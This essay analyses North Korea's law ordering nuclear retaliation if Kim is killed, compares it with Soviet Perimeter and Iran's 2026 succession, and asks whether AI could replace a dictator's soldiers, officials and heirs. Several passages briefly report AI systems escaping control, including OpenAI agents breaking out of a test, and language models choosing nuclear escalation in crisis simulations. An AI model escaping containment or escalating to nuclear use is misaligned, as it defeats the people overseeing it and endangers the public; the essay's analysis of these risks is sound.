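The Soviet Union put Perimeter into service in 1985. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from Valery Yarynich, a retired officer who had worked on Soviet command systems, and from the journalist David Hoffman, who interviewed him and others. In a crisis, the leadership would switch the system on. Sensors would look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as flashes, radiation and shaking ground, and the system would check whether it could still reach the military's high command. If it detected explosions and could not reach the command, a small crew of officers in a deep bunker would have the authority to launch rockets that flew across the country and radioed firing orders to the surviving missiles.

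Lee's article describes Perimeter as automatic, but by Hoffman's account, Soviet designers considered a version without people and rejected it. Perimeter kept a crew, who could notice that something was wrong. In September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer at another post, had correctly judged a satellite warning of five American missiles to be false. But a crew can also refuse a genuine order, so keeping one reduced the risk of a mistaken launch but brought back some of the doubt that a prepared order is supposed to remove.

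Yarynich argued that Perimeter made a hasty war less likely. A leader who received an unclear warning could switch it on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if the warning proved true. Perimeter might also have deterred an American attack, but the Soviet government kept it secret. North Korea, by contrast, has published its threat of automatic retaliation but revealed very little about the equipment behind it.

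The North Korean version could be more dangerous than Perimeter. Perimeter needed signs of nuclear explosions before its crew could act, whereas the 2022 law requires only an attack that endangers the command system. Conventional bombs on a communications bunker might be enough to trigger retaliation. Lee notes that North Korea's early-warning system is weak, so during a war its officers might struggle to distinguish a communications failure from the death of their leader.

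### From "automatically" to "may also delegate"

In September 2023 North Korea made building up its nuclear forces a permanent policy under its constitution, according to DW's *North Korea enshrines nuclear weapons in constitution* (2023). It revised the constitution again in March 2026. According to Cole's *North Korea drops new constitution* (2026), South Korea released the revised text that May, and North Korea put it online on 11 November after keeping its constitution off the internet for more than two years. Article 89 gives Kim command of the nuclear forces, and under it he "may also delegate" their use to the state nuclear command organisation.

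Analysts disagree about whether this is new. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026) describes it as the first mention of delegation in North Korea's nuclear command, and suggests a practical reason for it is that missiles moving around remote areas to avoid destruction can lose contact with the capital. According to 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026), the provision most likely publicises plans that have existed for years.

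The arsenal's growth supports the practical reason, whenever the plans began. Han (2026), in *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine*, estimates that the country had roughly 60 to 100 weapons in July 2026 and enough material for another 7 to 18 each year. One man can personally control a few missiles more easily than a hundred warheads spread among mobile units. The word "may" also lets Kim keep the power to himself until a crisis, and the prepared order would cover an attack that killed him before he had delegated anything.

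The same revision removed the assembly's power to dismiss Kim as chairman of the State Affairs Commission, the state's highest body. It also lets him veto laws and, between the assembly's sessions, dismiss the premier. This changes little in practice, because the assembly has never been able to overrule him. But it shows that he is willing to put some delegation in writing while removing even the formal limits on his own position.

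### What Iran's leadership change could teach Kim

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, an Israeli airstrike killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, at his offices. More than 40 officials died in the first strikes. An interim council that included the president and the head of the judiciary took over the next day, according to PBS. The Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful military force, kept firing missiles and drones at Israel and the Gulf states, according to Fortune (2026).

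By 9 March the Assembly of Experts, a body of 88 clerics, had chosen Khamenei's 56-year-old son, Mojtaba. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported signs of a rift among officials before the decision and noted that Mojtaba had never held an elected or appointed government post. Sykes (2026), in *Iran picks Khamenei’s son as next supreme leader, Fars says*, notes that this was the first hereditary succession since the 1979 revolution.

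The attack on Iran killed its ruler but did not stop retaliation or end the regime. Iran could rely on people for both because it had a constitutional procedure for choosing a leader and a military organisation with its own commanders, money and reasons to fight. A personalist ruler usually can't copy this without creating the independent power he fears. Iran also had no nuclear weapons, so its surviving commanders never had to decide whether to launch them, as a North Korean officer would.

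What North Korea's leaders learned from Iran is less clear. Andrei Lankov, a historian of North Korea at Kookmin University in Seoul, called Iran "the wake-up call" and said the North Koreans "must now be terrified". But Iran cannot have inspired the order to retaliate quoted in The News' *North Korea ‘will fire nuclear weapon’ if Kim is killed* (2026), because its wording is almost the same as that of the 2022 law. The article, which also quotes Lankov, presented the order as a change made after Khamenei's death. Michigan Public's *Kim vows to 'irreversibly' cement North Korea's nuclear status* (2026) describes a speech in March, about three weeks after the killing, in which Kim made that vow and said he was ready for either confrontation or peaceful coexistence. Iran may have strengthened his existing commitment to nuclear weapons, as Libya's fate had done before.

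### A young heir and AI-guided drones

In November 2022, two months after the law passed, North Korean state media showed Kim's daughter at the launch of a long-range missile. South Korean officials identify her as Kim Ju Ae and think she is about 13. South Korea's intelligence service described her as the likely heir in January 2024, and she travelled with her father to Beijing in September 2025. State media have not published her name, which leaves Kim free to choose another heir.

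Kim's heir is a child with no followers in the army, so he avoids the crown prince problem for now. But she could not command anything if he died this year, and her aunt, Kim Yo Jong, or a group of generals would probably rule in her name or compete to replace her. Kim knows from his own succession that such arrangements can end violently. He had been the public heir for only about fifteen months when his father died, and two years later he executed his uncle, Jang Song Thaek, whom many outsiders had expected to guide him. A prepared order to retaliate could protect Kim while his heir is too young to make the threat herself, though this is an inference from the timing.

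Kim's support for AI in weapons is better documented. In March 2025 state media reported that he had watched tests of attack drones that used AI, and that he wanted unmanned equipment and AI to have top priority in modernising the armed forces. At a party congress in February 2026 he ordered the development of AI and space technology for defence, according to the Institute for the Study of War.

South Korea's much better equipment is reason enough for Kim to want weapons that find their own way to a target, so his interest in them doesn't show that he wants to replace his soldiers. He has more than a million soldiers, and the thousands he sent to fight for Russia saw what cheap drones could do. There is no public evidence that he has given AI any part in the nuclear command system.

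### The argument that AI could replace subordinates and heirs

Even the most powerful ruler needs people to carry out orders, and those people can refuse. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, an elite security unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that sufficiently advanced AI could remove a ruler's dependence on people and preserve a government's goals for an extremely long time. MacAskill and Moorhouse also warn in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) of AI-enabled autocracies and of a takeover by the people who control superintelligence. They think AI that does the work of researchers could compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, which would leave institutions little time to react.

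As applied to a single ruler, the argument needs five premises:

1. AI and robots can do the work of the soldiers, police and officials on whom the ruler depends.
2. They obey the ruler reliably, and nobody else can take control of them.
3. The ruler is willing to hand this work to them.
4. They know enough about the country to carry out the ruler's wishes.
5. They continue after the ruler's death, and neither heirs nor foreign armies can stop them.

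All five would let a ruler's wishes outlast the ruler, and the first four would also free the ruler from the elite while alive. Finnveden and colleagues argue that such lasting control would be technically possible, but not that it is likely.

#### Doing without soldiers and officials

There is partial evidence that AI reduces the number of people a ruler needs. Drawing on earlier research, *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) states that AI has greatly reduced the cost and labour of mass surveillance. A 2023 study of Chinese local governments by Martin Beraja and colleagues found that places with more unrest bought more facial recognition, and that protests there then became less likely.

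But Sania and colleagues' comparison of six systems, including a predictive policing platform in Xinjiang and facial recognition in Russia, shows that many people are still involved. Developers, administrators and users all make choices that determine what a system does. Xinjiang's platform produces lists of people flagged as suspicious, and officials then have to visit, question and detain them. Drones have come closer to replacing people, yet both armies in Ukraine still need large numbers of crews and infantry. At the end of 2026, AI lets a ruler watch more people with fewer staff, but the ruler still needs people to make arrests and hold territory.

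#### Obedience

A ruler who replaces soldiers with AI still depends on the people who build, repair and update it. Suppose 50 engineers run a system that does the work of 100,000 guards. The ruler has far fewer people to keep loyal, but each one's loyalty matters much more. Guards who want to overthrow a ruler have to recruit others and risk betrayal, while one engineer might change whose orders the system follows. A ruler could divide access so that several people must approve any change, much as coup-proofing divides an army. This is safer, but it brings back some of the dependence that AI was supposed to remove. Buying the system abroad could also give a foreign government access to it.

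The AI system may not obey. Scott Veitch, a legal scholar at the University of Hong Kong, argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) that autonomous AI is beginning to escape the institutions that could hold it to account, and that the strictest authoritarian states are as vulnerable as democracies. His argument is theoretical, and it may underestimate how much a state can do by controlling chips, electricity and companies. But a dictator's usual methods seem poorly suited to controlling AI. An officer may obey because the police have his family, but threats of that kind have no obvious equivalent for software. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July 2026, although the company had strong reasons to contain them.

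Finnveden and colleagues assume that developers will have solved how to make AI do what its operators intend. If they haven't, a ruler who hands the security forces over to AI will no longer be able to punish subordinates who disobey him. That may be the strongest reason to doubt that the scheme would work soon.

#### Would a ruler let go?

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that political leaders will not give machines the most important decision of their lives, and that authoritarian leaders are even less inclined to. It cites China's rule that only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a nuclear launch. Probasco and colleagues examined the Chinese military's requests for AI tools and found none that concerned nuclear decisions. Rulers also have good reason to distrust AI advice in a crisis, since language models playing out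 international crises in a King's College London study turned to nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the simulations.

North Korea's law both supports and limits this argument. Kim has kept the decision for himself, as the argument predicts, but he has arranged for others to carry it out when he cannot stop them. Perimeter was similar, because the leadership had to switch it on. Rulers who refuse to share a decision may be willing to let machines carry it out. In that case, such systems are dangerous less because a machine might choose war than because nobody can reconsider the ruler's decision.

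The same distinction applies to domestic rule. A ruler stays in charge of a police system that finds and reports suspected plotters, or that locks a suspect general out of the communications network on the ruler's order. Autocrats therefore have little reason to reject AI in domestic rule altogether. They are most likely to resist giving it the power to choose policies, officials or an heir.

#### What the machine would know

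Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued in a 2022 *Foreign Affairs* article, *Spirals of Delusion*, that AI could make dictators' information worse. In a democracy, elections and newspapers can reveal that an algorithm is wrong. Under a dictator, the data reflect censorship and fear, and the algorithm repeats the distortion. The ruler mistakes the result for an objective view of the country, and his next orders produce more distorted data.

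Some research supports their concern. In 2021 Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts compared language software trained on Baidu's censored online encyclopedia with software trained on the Chinese version of Wikipedia. The software trained on the censored text associated words such as "democracy" with more negative terms, although no one had programmed it to.

As in the Chinese army, false information does less harm where a camera or satellite can measure something directly. Finding out what people think is harder, because they conceal it. A ruler might learn exactly where every officer was last night and still not know which of them would obey in a coup.

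Stalin and Mao both stayed in power despite terrible information, so the argument by Farrell, Newman and Wallace gives more reason to expect bad decisions than a quick loss of power. An AI could carry out a misinformed ruler's wishes very efficiently.

#### After the ruler's death

Finnveden and colleagues explain how AI might keep a set of goals stable. People forget, change their minds and die, but computers can store exact copies of an AI system in many places and correct errors in them. If a later version interpreted the ruler's wishes differently, an earlier copy could be used to check it. The system would therefore avoid the gradual drift that changes human institutions.

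An AI meant to preserve a ruler's wishes after his death would have to prevent what happened in North Korea. After Kim Il Sung died in 1994, the state declared him its eternal president and made reunification with the South a lasting national goal. His grandson, Kim Jong Un, has removed that goal from the constitution. Kim Il Sung's name appears once in the new text, compared with 21 times in the 2023 version, according to the Institute for the Study of War. Under the new preamble, as translated in the Pyongyang Examiner's *Constitution of the Democratic People’s Republic of Korea (2026)*, the state must act on "the leader's ideas and intentions", which in practice means those of the living leader. Documents and loyal officials are therefore not enough to bind a ruler's successors, even when backed by an elaborate personality cult.

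An AI meant to bind a ruler's heir would last only as long as the heir wanted to keep it, unless the heir had no way to switch it off. But if nobody could switch it off, a mistake in the ruler's instructions would become permanent, and the ruler might be unable to correct it even while alive. An ageing ruler would also have to trust that nobody with access would alter the instructions during his last illness.

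Foreign states are another obstacle. Finnveden and colleagues' strongest conclusion applies to an institution that most of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to create and defend. A ruler of one medium-sized country would be in a much weaker position, because other countries could bomb his data centres or become richer than his. A ruler who controlled superintelligence long before anyone else might overcome this, but North Korea's ruler is not in that position.

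A dictator might still want the system because it could help him while he is alive. Officials desert a dying ruler partly because his promises and threats will soon be worthless. If they believed that his AI would go on rewarding and punishing them after his death, they would have less reason to move to the heir early, and he could name an heir more safely. This would be the domestic equivalent of Kim's order to retaliate, since a threat about what happens after the ruler's death would protect him before it. But officials would also have to believe that the heir would leave the system running, and most of them have seen heirs undo their predecessors' arrangements.

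### What kind of AI these rulers would want

These incentives favour obedient AI over AI that is merely powerful. A ruler who fears the palace guard has a strong reason to buy surveillance tools, drones and systems that check on subordinates, and to keep them with a small trusted team. The most capable general models are riskier, because they need many skilled engineers and might behave in ways nobody ordered. Sanctions bar North Korea from buying advanced chips openly, so it hardly has a choice, while China could afford both kinds.

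A ruler who accepted all five premises might instead want to race despite the risk, because coming second could be disastrous if the first government to control superintelligence could keep power permanently. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries, partly to prevent anyone from gaining that kind of control. But such a ruler could see this policy as an attempt by rivals to gain it first.

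Autocrats have an interest in some safety agreements because they fear disobedient AI. Research on keeping AI under control would protect them too, and they would give up little by exchanging warnings about systems that escape control. But a ruler wants AI to stay under his own control, and research that makes it more obedient also makes the argument's second premise easier to satisfy. Fear of disobedient AI would give him no reason to accept limits on police surveillance or on robots that can fire on crowds.

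Rules on AI in nuclear command are harder still for North Korea, which voted against the United Nations resolution on them. A ban on AI would not cover an order that officers carry out by hand. Inspectors who checked how the order works would also learn how to disable it, which is what an attacker would most need to know. Kim might gain from limits on the AI that helps enemies find leaders and missile launchers. American forces used AI to sort through targets in the war on Iran and struck more than 10,000 in the first four weeks, according to AI Frontiers. But Kim refuses to discuss his nuclear weapons, so it is hard to see what he could offer in return for such limits.

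More modest agreements would reduce the risk that the 2022 law creates. The United States and South Korea could warn Pyongyang before exercises that might look like an attack on its leaders, and North Korea could answer when South Korea calls about an accident. North Korea stopped answering South Korea's regular calls in April 2023.
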